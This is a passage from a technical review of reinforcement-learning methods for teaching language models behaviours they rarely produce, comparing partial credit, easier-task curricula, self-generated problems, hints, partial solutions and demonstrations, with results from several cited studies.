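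Partial credit helps only if the missing behaviour itself can be divided into parts. Suppose nine tests of the customer-lookup function use ordinary names and one uses hostile input. A function that pastes the name into the command passes only the nine ordinary tests. If all eight attempts do this, they all score 0.9, every advantage is zero, and GRPO provides no more training signal than if they had all scored zero. Partial credit can also mislead, because a flawed design may pass more tests than an unfinished version of the right one.

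### A warm-up with credit per test

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried partial credit on tape-reading programs like those in the RESD experiments. Each program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern of symbols, such as GGRBB. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures don't rule out a success rate of about 0.02%, but GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

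When the reward was the share of tests passed, scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. The tests may explain the plateau, since a program that accepts every tape earns credit for every test whose correct result is "accept".

Sun and colleagues then switched a model that had warmed up on per-test credit to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its attempts passed. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, on the test problems as well. At 768 attempts per step, the model made about 346,000 attempts in those 450 steps, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 complete passes. The warm-up only had to make successes common enough for GRPO to sample some.

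This is strong evidence that training can teach a base model a behaviour it practically never produces, without showing it a solution. But the evidence is narrow, because all the problems come from one template and the same method of constructing a program solves them all. On a harder family of tape problems, the per-test score rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed all its tests.

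Saving successful programs and reusing them when the same problem came up again made the jump happen earlier. So did showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue writing, but this made training less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the failures.

### Credit for steps towards a known answer

A developer who knows the solution to a mathematics problem can reward steps towards it, even without tests to run. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this for a single competition problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 51. Both counts include *x* = *y* = 0,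 so the answer is 117.

A 32-billion-parameter model judged each attempt against five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the double-counted pair. Later milestones earned more, to discourage stopping early, and all five together earned 0.6. An attempt also earned 1 for the correct answer, 117, or 0.6 for the near miss 118. It lost points for repeating steps or leaving out the final answer box.

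In a simpler task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. The partial reward was 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text, where edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation. The table shows how often models produced the exact answer or quotation. Clay and colleagues also trained some models to avoid the target before reinforcement learning began, and the second row shows results for one of them.

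| Task and model | Before | After pass/fail reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same, with the target suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards, their term for partial credit, can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model. The table supports a weaker claim, because partial credit worked only where the model had already produced the target at least once in about 320 attempts. The model that reached 92.2% had started with 5 successes in 128. Partial credit never led to an exact match where the starting rate was zero.

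The suppressed model did make progress on the competition problem. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for answering 118. It may have learned to do everything except answer 117, the only thing its earlier training had punished.

Rewarding a learner by edit distance is also close to giving it a demonstration. By changing one character at a time and checking the score, the learner could reconstruct the whole quotation without seeing it. The developer has in effect supplied the text, though the learner needs many attempts to recover it.

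### When finer credit has nothing to divide

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several methods for giving credit more finely, and all of them failed. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections, and the model must write the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch. With ten branches and paths of ten nodes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded during training with a pass/fail reward.

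VinePPO scores each step of an attempt by how much it improves the chance of success. It estimates that chance by having the model finish the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If none of these continuations reaches the right answer, both estimates are 0, so the step's score is also 0. VinePPO can therefore identify which steps deserve credit only when some continuations succeed. A test suite can give a failed program partial credit even when no attempt succeeds.

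A related method, Progress Rewards, has another model finish the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh used helper models that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of steps, respectively, received a non-zero score. The trained model still never solved the task, and its responses often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the model in training. A step that helps a capable solver may not help a model that can't carry out the next step.

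The remaining method trains the model to get at least one success in a batch of attempts. When nearly every attempt fails, it puts very large weights on the failures, which also produced repetitive text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model prevented the repetition, but the model still learned nothing.

All of these methods worked on graphs with three branches and three-node paths, which the base model already solved about 20% of the time. They therefore failed on the large graphs because there were no successful attempts to learn from, not because of a bug in the methods.

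### Why easier graphs helped

Ordinary pass/fail training did work on the large graphs once Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches and five-node paths. They did not change the algorithm or add any worked solutions.

Practice on the small graphs helps because the large ones need the same operations. A five-node path takes four steps and a ten-node path takes nine. If the model follows each connection correctly 40% of the time, and we ignore the search for the right branch, it completes 2.6% of the short paths and 0.03% of the long ones. GRPO can learn from the short paths. If practice raises reliability to 95% per step, the model completes 63% of the long paths, including those it never completed before. One of the helper models, trained only on the five-branch graphs, solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones.

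Easier graphs of other shapes did not help:

- With two branches and five-node paths, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. On a ten-branch graph it usually stopped too soon.
- With five branches and two-node paths, it learned to look up the destination in the list of connections. It never learned to go down a branch and come back.

In both cases, the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half, so its average reward stalled at about 0.5. The easy task had a simpler solution that didn't work on the hard one. A developer may not be able to tell in advance whether an easy task has such a solution, but may not need to. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model learned to solve every kind.

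Transfer between tape programs, like transfer between puzzle rules, depended on what the tasks had in common. Sun and colleagues replaced the per-test warm-up with two stages of easier practice, first on basic problems and then on one of two problem families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master the target problems when the second stage involved accepting tapes that match a more general pattern, but not when it involved reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold.

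In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had a model practise writing basic programs that simulate bouncing objects, some of which it could already write. It then solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder problems and 15% to 50% of medium ones, but fewer than 10% of the hardest ones tested. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two practised features, such as moving boxes and gravity, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new idea, such as recognising that a path repeats exactly.

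### Problems the model writes for itself

These ladders all relied on someone who knew how to make the task easier. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could build its own ladder. They began with competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. That result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and the model solved some of the problems when they sampled it again.

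The SOAR method uses two copies of the model. A teacher writes problems with answers, and a student trains on a batch of 64 of them for ten steps. The teacher is rewarded for how much the student improves on a sample of the hard problems, which the teacher never sees. When the student improves enough, it becomes the new starting point, and SOAR keeps the batch that helped.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained a fresh student on up to 256 saved self-written problems and half of the hard problems, and tested it on the other half of the hard problems. On the hard problems from MATH, a student trained without the self-written problems solved 9.6% within 32 attempts. Adding the self-written problems raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while training without them but sampling four times as many attempts raised it by only 2.8. On a second set of competition problems, the self-written problems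 added 4.2 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 63% of the self-written problems were well-posed and only 33% had a fully correct solution. One problem is to find "the value of *x*" given a formula for *f*(*x*), and the listed answer is 2. Sundaram and colleagues think that variety and coherence matter more than correct answers for a model in this position. They compared SOAR with a teacher rewarded for writing problems of medium difficulty, regardless of whether these improved performance on the hard ones. That teacher wrote correct solutions 55% of the time, but its problems were much more alike and helped less. One of three such teachers led to almost no progress on any benchmark.

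A model may therefore be able to write useful practice for problems it can hardly ever solve. The trained teacher was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems itself. But the hard problems were occasionally solved, so SOAR shows that practice can raise a low success rate faster than direct training does. It does not establish that a model can improve from a success rate of exactly zero.

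SOAR also takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026), which reimplemented SOAR because no public version existed, counted 16 training runs for each update of the teacher. Its own method avoids these runs by rewarding a new problem if training on it would move the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a reference problem. When the problem-writer could see the reference problem, 96% of the eligible problems were near copies of it after 75 rounds. An extra reward for novelty reduced the copying.

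### Agreement on easier problems

*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes STONE, a method that, unlike SOAR, needs no answer key for the hard problems. STONE picks problems on which a model's eight attempts disagree. The model writes three easier problems for each and attempts each easier problem eight times. STONE keeps up to two easier problems per original, and only those on which at least six attempts agree.

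The idea is that a wrong step anywhere in a long solution can change the answer, so attempts at long problems rarely agree. When one answer got at least half of Qwen3-4B's votes on an uncertain problem, it was wrong 31% of the time. Agreement is a better guide on easier problems. Claude Opus 5 judged 78% of the kept problems to be well-posed and correctly answered, and the share was about as high when the vote on the original problem was wrong.

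As in SDPO, the model then acts as its own teacher, here with the worked easier problems in its prompt. When the models answered without a long reasoning trace first, Qwen3-4B rose from 41.0% to 54.2% across five mathematics benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B from 43.6% to 66.3%. Under the same training recipe, a teacher that saw the true solution raised the two models only to 44.9% and 50.4%.

These gains seem more likely to come from the smaller model learning how the teacher works through problems than from easier problems serving as steps to harder ones. The teacher solved 47% of a sample of the selected problems with the easier problems in its prompt, and 46% without them. After training, the smaller model's answers were longer and contained "Wait" much more often, although the extra length alone doesn't account for the gain.

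The same models also score about 75% when allowed a long reasoning trace, so most of the improvement recovers ability they already had. With the trace switched on, STONE added only about 3 points. STONE also selects problems on which the model is unsure, so its results provide little evidence about problems the model never solves. Chen and colleagues also assume that errors at different steps are independent and that the model gets each basic step right more than half the time. These assumptions would fail if the model had a fixed misconception.

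Easier problems can also lower performance. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Right Questions*, gave a model one self-written easier problem and its solution just before the real question, without any training. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's average success rate on hard competition problems from 69.8% to 72.8%. Some of the easier problems helped a great deal, but others lowered the success rate.

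### How far apart to set the rungs

An easier task needs to be easy enough to produce successes and hard enough to leave something to learn. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, found that problems toward the easier end of this range worked better. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini wrote variants of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. These variants raised the smaller model's score on two recent years of AIME problems from 5.6% to 16.5%. Variants of problems it solved less than half the time helped less. A fixed set of similar synthetic problems, of the same total size, raised the score to 14.5%, so adjusting the difficulty each round added about one correct answer out of 60.

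In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) gave a model existing arithmetic problems in order of its current success rate on them. Going slightly beyond medium difficulty raised test accuracy from 64.5% to 65.9%, and going further lowered it to 64.1%. Both studies suggest that a developer should re-measure difficulty as the model changes, though the effects in both were small.

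*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) creates intermediate problems from a hard one. It breaks the hard problem into a tree of smaller ones, uses a teacher model to generate harder variants of the smallest, and combines these step by step into new large problems. It keeps only those that the model in training can sometimes solve. Training GPT-OSS-120B on these problems raised its average score across eight benchmarks by 8.6 points, compared with 5.8 for training on existing problems of suitable difficulty.

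### What the developer still supplies

None of these designs shows the model a solution to the task it is failing, but each takes something from outside:

| Design | Success rate before training | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Per-test warm-up | 0 in 128 attempts per problem | Test cases and a generator of similar problems |
| Milestone credit | 3.9% | The answer, five milestones and a larger model as judge |
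| Edit distance, where it worked | 0.3% to 0.5% | The complete target text |
| Mixed graphs | No success seen | Graphs of several sizes, with their correct paths |
| SOAR | 0 in 128 attempts when selected | Checked answers to the hard problems |
| STONE | About 46% on a sample | Problem statements |
| *Question Begets Question* | 5.6% | Problems and answers from a stronger model |

In the ten-test example, a pass/fail verdict provides about 2.5 millionths of a bit of information per attempt, while the number of tests passed provides about 2.3 bits. Counting passed tests takes no extra work if a program already has a test suite, but writing five milestones for a competition problem requires someone who has solved it.

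Neither partial credit nor easier tasks work for the in-house database library. Its notation for a customer's name is a single fact the model doesn't know, and a test that runs the query gives no credit for a near miss. Even the simplest exercise, a query with one name in it, requires the notation, so no easier task can lead up to it.

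## Hints, partial solutions and demonstrations from outside

When neither partial credit nor easier tasks can lead a model to the in-house library's notation, someone who knows the library can supply it. The amount of help can vary. A topic hint could be just "untrusted input". A strategy hint adds what to do, such as passing the customer's name to the database separately. The opening of a solution gives the first lines of a working function, a full solution gives all of it, and a set of demonstrations gives full solutions to many similar tasks. How much help a model needs depends on what it is missing, since a topic or strategy hint would not include the notation.

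### Training with help that will disappear

The model eventually has to work without the hint, so the developer must decide whether to keep it in the prompt when training on a successful hinted attempt. Keeping it makes the response more likely given the task and the hint. Any improvement on the task alone then has to come through the parameters that both prompts share. The developer can instead remove the hint, as in self-distillation, and train the model to write the same response from the task alone.

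Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, compared keeping the hint in training updates with removing it, using about 4,500 mathematics problems that had produced no correct attempt in an earlier training run. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 59.2% on six benchmarks after training with the hint kept and 56.5% after training with it removed. Removing the hint may make updates less stable because text written with a hint can be very unlikely without it. But Song and colleagues got good results by removing a critique in the same way, so neither option is always better.

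Keeping the hint has its own risk. Zhu and Han point out that an update that improves attempts with the hint can raise or lower performance without it. They therefore argue that a schedule should move as much training as possible to the problem without the hint.

### Topics and strategies

In self-distillation, only the self-teacher is given the help, so none has to be withdrawn from the student, the model in training. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied what the self-teacher was shown. This teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model that scored the student's attempts token by token, much as in SDPO. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions for three sizes of Qwen3.

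| What the self-teacher sees | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (18 tokens) | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| A way to view the problem (25 tokens) | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Named strategy (39 tokens) | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Full solution (657 tokens) | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |

Giving the teacher a topic as a hint worked about as well as giving it a full solution. The differences between contexts are small, and most come from single training runs, scored at their best checkpoint on each competition. The hints may also have contributed little to the gain over the untrained model, because the teacher used the model's long reasoning mode while the student did not. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the same mismatch,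 a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved even when its teacher saw only the problem.

Hints can also go into the learning model's prompt. In the method of Xia and colleagues, when all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, a second model reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The learning model makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the eight made with the best-scoring hint replace the failed ones. As the model improves, it fails all eight attempts less often, so hints become rarer.

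The score is higher for hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures, and lower when the correct responses depend heavily on the hint. A suggestion to factor an expression is penalised less than the factorisation itself, because the model might have tried factoring without a hint. On one geometry problem, 13% of attempts succeeded with an 18-word strategy as the hint, and 38% succeeded with a 108-word hint that set up the equations. Penalising dependence raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.7% to 24.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 42.7% to 44.2% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Plain GRPO reached 21.9% and 41.1%.

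These scores are better evidence for the method than Xia and colleagues' proven bound on unhinted success. The bound uses the total log-ratio of a response's probabilities with and without the hint, but the penalty divides this total by the response's length. If a 1,000-token response has an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token, the total is 10. The bound guarantees only that unhinted success is at least 1/22,000 of hinted success, yet the penalty lowers the hint's score by about 3%.

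### Hints the model writes for itself

Liao and colleagues have the model write its own hints. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model reads the reference solution, condenses it into a short plan, and tries again with the plan in its prompt. If it still fails, it writes a more detailed plan, up to three levels of detail. Each time it returns to a problem, it first tries without a hint, so it stops getting hints on problems it has learned to solve. The table shows the share of 15,000 training problems on which no attempt was ever correct.

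| Model | Base model | During GRPO | With self-written hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

For Llama, the hints made about 1,500 more problems usable than GRPO did. A problem counts as usable if the model solves it with a hint, so the table does not show how many of these problems the model later solved alone. When tested without hints on six benchmarks, average accuracy was 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and training Qwen2.5-7B took 2.3 times as long.

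Hints help more when they are updated as the model trains. Plans written by the current model worked better than plans written before training, even when the researchers rotated through ten of the older plans per problem. Self-written hints also led to better results than a rival method that used hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2, although the two methods differ in other ways.

Liao and colleagues describe this as learning only from self-generated hints. The model writes the plan in its own words but derives it from a reference solution, so the plan can contain information the model lacked. If the reference function for the database task contains the in-house notation, the model can copy it into its plan and then into its next attempt. The limit on what a model can learn from its own output does not apply, because part of the input came from whoever wrote the reference. Without the reference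 solution, the plan would be an ordinary self-critique.

### Why half a solution can save more than half the work

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how showing a model the opening of a solution can reduce the number of samples it needs to about the square root of the original number. Suppose a solution has two stages and the model gets each right once in a thousand attempts, so it solves the whole problem once in a million. If the model is shown the first stage, it needs only about a thousand attempts on average to succeed.

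More generally, let *a* be the chance that the model writes the opening itself and *b* the chance that it finishes correctly from there. The chance of success by this route is *ab* if the model must write the opening and *b* if it is given the opening, so the hint multiplies the chance by 1/*a*. This factor depends on how unlikely the opening is, not on how long it is. Showing the beginning helps little if the difficult idea comes near the end.

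The argument assumes that the algorithm learns nothing when every attempt fails, which is true of GRPO with pass/fail rewards. The square-root saving also requires that the model be about as likely to write the opening itself as to finish the solution from there. The proof that learning succeeds makes a stronger assumption, treating the model as a table with a separate probability for each answer to each question, and the hint as a shortlist of those answers. In this table, raising the probability of an answer found with the hint also raises its probability without the hint. Real models have to learn this transfer, and the proof does not show that they will.

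### Taking the opening away

Li and colleagues put the first half of a written solution in the prompt for 100 training updates, then only the first quarter for 1,900 more. A final stage without hints brought no further gain. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model had failed all eight attempts at 3,812 of about 26,000 candidate problems. It still failed every attempt at 3,155 of these when given the first quarter of the solution, but at only 143 when given the first half, so for most of them the useful part came after the first quarter.

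Training with hints raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, tested without hints, from 53.1% to 63.3%. Training without hints on the same problems for the same number of updates raised it to 60.4%. The hinted run had already reached 61.1% after 1,100 updates. In this experiment, hints roughly halved the training time, but most of the gain did not require them.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the opening during training. The model continues the opening as if it were its own text, and training changes only the probabilities of the continuation. Every ten updates, a controller lengthens or shortens the openings to keep the success rate near 50%, where GRPO's signal is strongest. Harder problems get slightly longer openings. During the last fifth of training, the maximum length shrinks to zero.

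With the same compute, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new problems to 48.2%, compared with 30.1% for plain GRPO and 36.2% for fixed-length openings. Accuracy still reached 44.8% without the final withdrawal stage, in which the model practises only on bare problems, so most of the improvement had transferred to bare problems before that stage.

Before training, the model had failed all 16 attempts at some problems. After training, it solved about 17% of these in a single attempt and 22% within 16, so it was fairly reliable on the few it could solve. Sixteen failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 17%, so the model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. On the new problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 32.8% to 56.3%, which means that the model solved at least 35% of those it had previously failed. It is unclear why this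 share is higher than the 22% for the original failures.

Zhu and Han used a stricter definition of failure, starting from the 147 problems with no success in 64 attempts. The stronger model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 136 of them in numbered steps, and Zhu and Han kept the 128 with the shortest text. Each problem has a limit on how many steps the prompt may show, which at first allows the whole solution. On each visit to a problem, the schedule draws a number of steps between zero and the limit. If at least half of the eight attempts succeed, that number becomes the new limit. The limit never rises after failures, because the model may succeed after more training. By the end, about 60% of visits showed no steps, compared with 40% under an older method that restores help after failures.

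Zhu and Han tested the models without help on 22 other problems that the base model had also failed 64 times. With eight attempts at each problem, the base model got one of 176 answers right, the model trained with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems got 42, and the model trained on the guided schedule got 56. On 90 competition problems with 256 attempts at each, the base model solved 57.8%, the GRPO model 60.0% and the guided model 70.0%. The guided model therefore solved more problems, rather than only solving familiar ones more often, though ordinary GRPO also made some of the 22 problems solvable.

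### Solutions to the wrong problem

A full solution gives a model the facts and steps it needs and an example of how to write out a solution. Ichihara and colleagues separated the two by giving the self-teacher a solution to a different problem. In the table, Qwen3-4B is both student and teacher, with the long reasoning mode switched off for both. HMMT and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| What the self-teacher sees besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
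|---|---|---|---|
| Its solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| That solution with an error and a wrong answer | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
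| No training | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |

Giving the teacher a single flawed solution to an unrelated algebra problem worked better than giving it the correct solution to each problem. In this experiment, the example must have helped mainly by changing how the teacher writes, such as how it structures an argument and when it stops. The choice of example still mattered. After training with the 1 + 1 example, the student's answers averaged 19,000 tokens, about three times as long as with the algebra solution.

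Each row comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. The models were also recovering an ability they already had. After the best training in the paper, Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% on AIME 2024 without its reasoning mode, but its developers report 76.0% with the mode switched on. The result is weak evidence about problems that the model cannot solve in either mode.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) that examples of reasoning can teach a model a missing habit even when they end in wrong answers. With the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a small Qwen model improved far more than a Llama model of the same size. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked from dead ends, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of these habits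 before the reinforcement learning, and examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct ones.

This would not work for the in-house library. A demonstration with the wrong notation could teach the model to keep customer names out of the command, but the library would still reject the query. A demonstration has to be correct about any fact the model lacks, such as the library's notation, even though an incorrect or unrelated one can be enough when the model only lacks a habit.

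### A few thousand demonstrations

Demonstrations usually come before reinforcement learning. The model first copies the examples, then trains on its own attempts with no examples in the prompt. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this sequence to teach models to list the sub-questions of a complicated question before searching for answers. Reinforcement learning alone, with extra rewards for following a plan, failed for most of the models. Some did not vary their attempts enough to find the behaviour, and others started well and then collapsed. Some could not yet condense search results, which following a plan requires.

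Qwen2.5-3B learned to plan after the researchers trained it to condense search results. It then wrote 4,500 demonstrations with correct answers. Every other model learned to plan after copying these demonstrations and continuing with reinforcement learning. Across 12 model setups, accuracy on questions needing several searches averaged 5.3 percentage points higher than with a method that condenses results but does not plan. Demonstrations from a 72-billion-parameter model worked slightly worse. The other models therefore learned from outside examples, but the planning behaviour in those examples came from a small model that had practised an easier skill first.

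### The cost of copying unlikely text

Training a model to copy text changes it most at the tokens it gave low probability. The push on each token is proportional to one minus its current probability, so a token with a probability of 1% gets a push 99 times as strong as one with a probability of 99%. Some of these unlikely tokens make up the step the model was missing, but others only reflect another model's phrasing or habits, and training pushes equally hard on those.

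Liao and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. They also tested LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the model's own attempts in each GRPO group with one of these solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
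| Copying DeepSeek-R1 | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| LUFFY | 14.7% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |

Copying outside solutions through fine-tuning made all three models much worse. LUFFY helped one model but harmed the other two. During LUFFY training, Llama's response lengths swung widely and Qwen3's rewards started very low. A limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer may explain part of the losses, if the models had learned to write answers as long as DeepSeek-R1's. In the DeepMath-103K comparison, fine-tuning on outside solutions widened coverage, so copying is not always harmful.

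Outside text can also help a model more when used as hints than when used as fine-tuning data. When Zhu and Han fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the full solutions to their 128 problems, its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 36.8% to 39.8%. Showing the model parts of those solutions as hints during reinforcement learning raised the average to 47.3%, but took far more computation.

### Success that depends on the help

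A developer can avoid another model's style by having the model write its own solutions with the reference solution in view. But Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Steer, Don't Tell* that such solutions may teach the model little. They trained Qwen3-8B until reinforcement learning no longer improved it, then collected 197 problems it had failed 64 times. With the reference solutions in its prompt, the model could write correct solutions to all of them. After fine-tuning on its own solutions and more reinforcement learning, it averaged 62.0% on three competitions, compared with 61.9% after continued reinforcement learning alone. A smaller Qwen model scored 47.7% with the extra solutions and 52.2% without them.

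A model that can see the answer can skip the work of finding it. It may quote a result before deriving it, or refer to a hint that will not be there later. Wu and colleagues therefore restrict each step to what the model might do unaided. They first use the reference solution to write a diagnosis of a failed attempt, without giving the answer. At each token, they then discard every option whose probability without the diagnosis is 2% or less, and choose among the rest according to the probabilities with it. As a simplified example with whole steps in place of tokens:

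| Next step | Without the diagnosis | With it | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the expression | 94.9% | 10% | 25% |
| Factor the expression | 5% | 30% | 75% |
| Quote the final result | 0.1% | 60% | 0% |

With 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved 93% of the 197 problems with unrestricted guidance and 32% with the restriction. But the restriction cut phrases that gave away the help from about 25 per response to almost none. Repeating the process for up to four rounds, with a new diagnosis of each failure, produced correct solutions to 147 problems. Fine-tuning on these solutions and resuming reinforcement learning raised the larger model to 66.8% and the smaller one to 57.4%, so the models learned more from the restricted solutions even though these covered fewer problems.

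A solution can pass the 2% test at every step and still be practically impossible to sample in full. If it needs 20 unusual choices, each with a probability of 5%, the model would write it about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Guidance can lead the model to such a solution without adding any step that the model would never take. But the same test would discard the in-house notation, which the model almost never writes. The test keeps a response close to what the model can already do, so guidance restricted by it cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.

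### When demonstrations are necessary, not just faster

An experiment can show that outside help is necessary only if a comparison run without that help fails on the same problems with similar computation. Most of these studies don't meet this standard. Li and colleagues got most of their improvement without hints, and ordinary GRPO produced correct answers to some of Zhu and Han's held-out failures. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO left only 1.3% of training problems without a success.

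The strongest evidence that outside help is necessary comes from runs with almost nothing to reinforce. On Liao and colleagues' 4,500 hardest problems, training without hints improved Qwen3-4B only slightly, and its accuracy then declined with further training. One of Qian and colleagues' Llama models failed to learn even the simpler method, which involves no planning, until it had copied demonstrations. In Qu's synthetic task, two models that knew both operations learned to combine them only after seeing worked examples of the combination. Each case shows only that one training method failed within one budget, so a different method might have worked.

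Together, the studies suggest that a model needs outside content when these conditions hold:

- The model is unlikely to succeed even once in the whole training budget, either on the bare task or after its own critique and the available test results.
- No easier task or partial reward teaches the missing part. Qwen2.5-3B needed no demonstrations of planning because it could learn to condense search results first.
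- The content includes what the model lacks. For a habit, an example from another problem may be enough, but a missing fact has to be stated correctly.
- The model can make use of the content. Even with a full solution in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes failed all eight attempts at one of Zhu and Han's 147 problems.

Even then, the content can be something other than a demonstration. For the in-house library, a page of documentation or an error message that includes the notation would do. If the library returns only "syntax error" and has no documentation, the developer has to supply the notation, but one working line of code may be enough.
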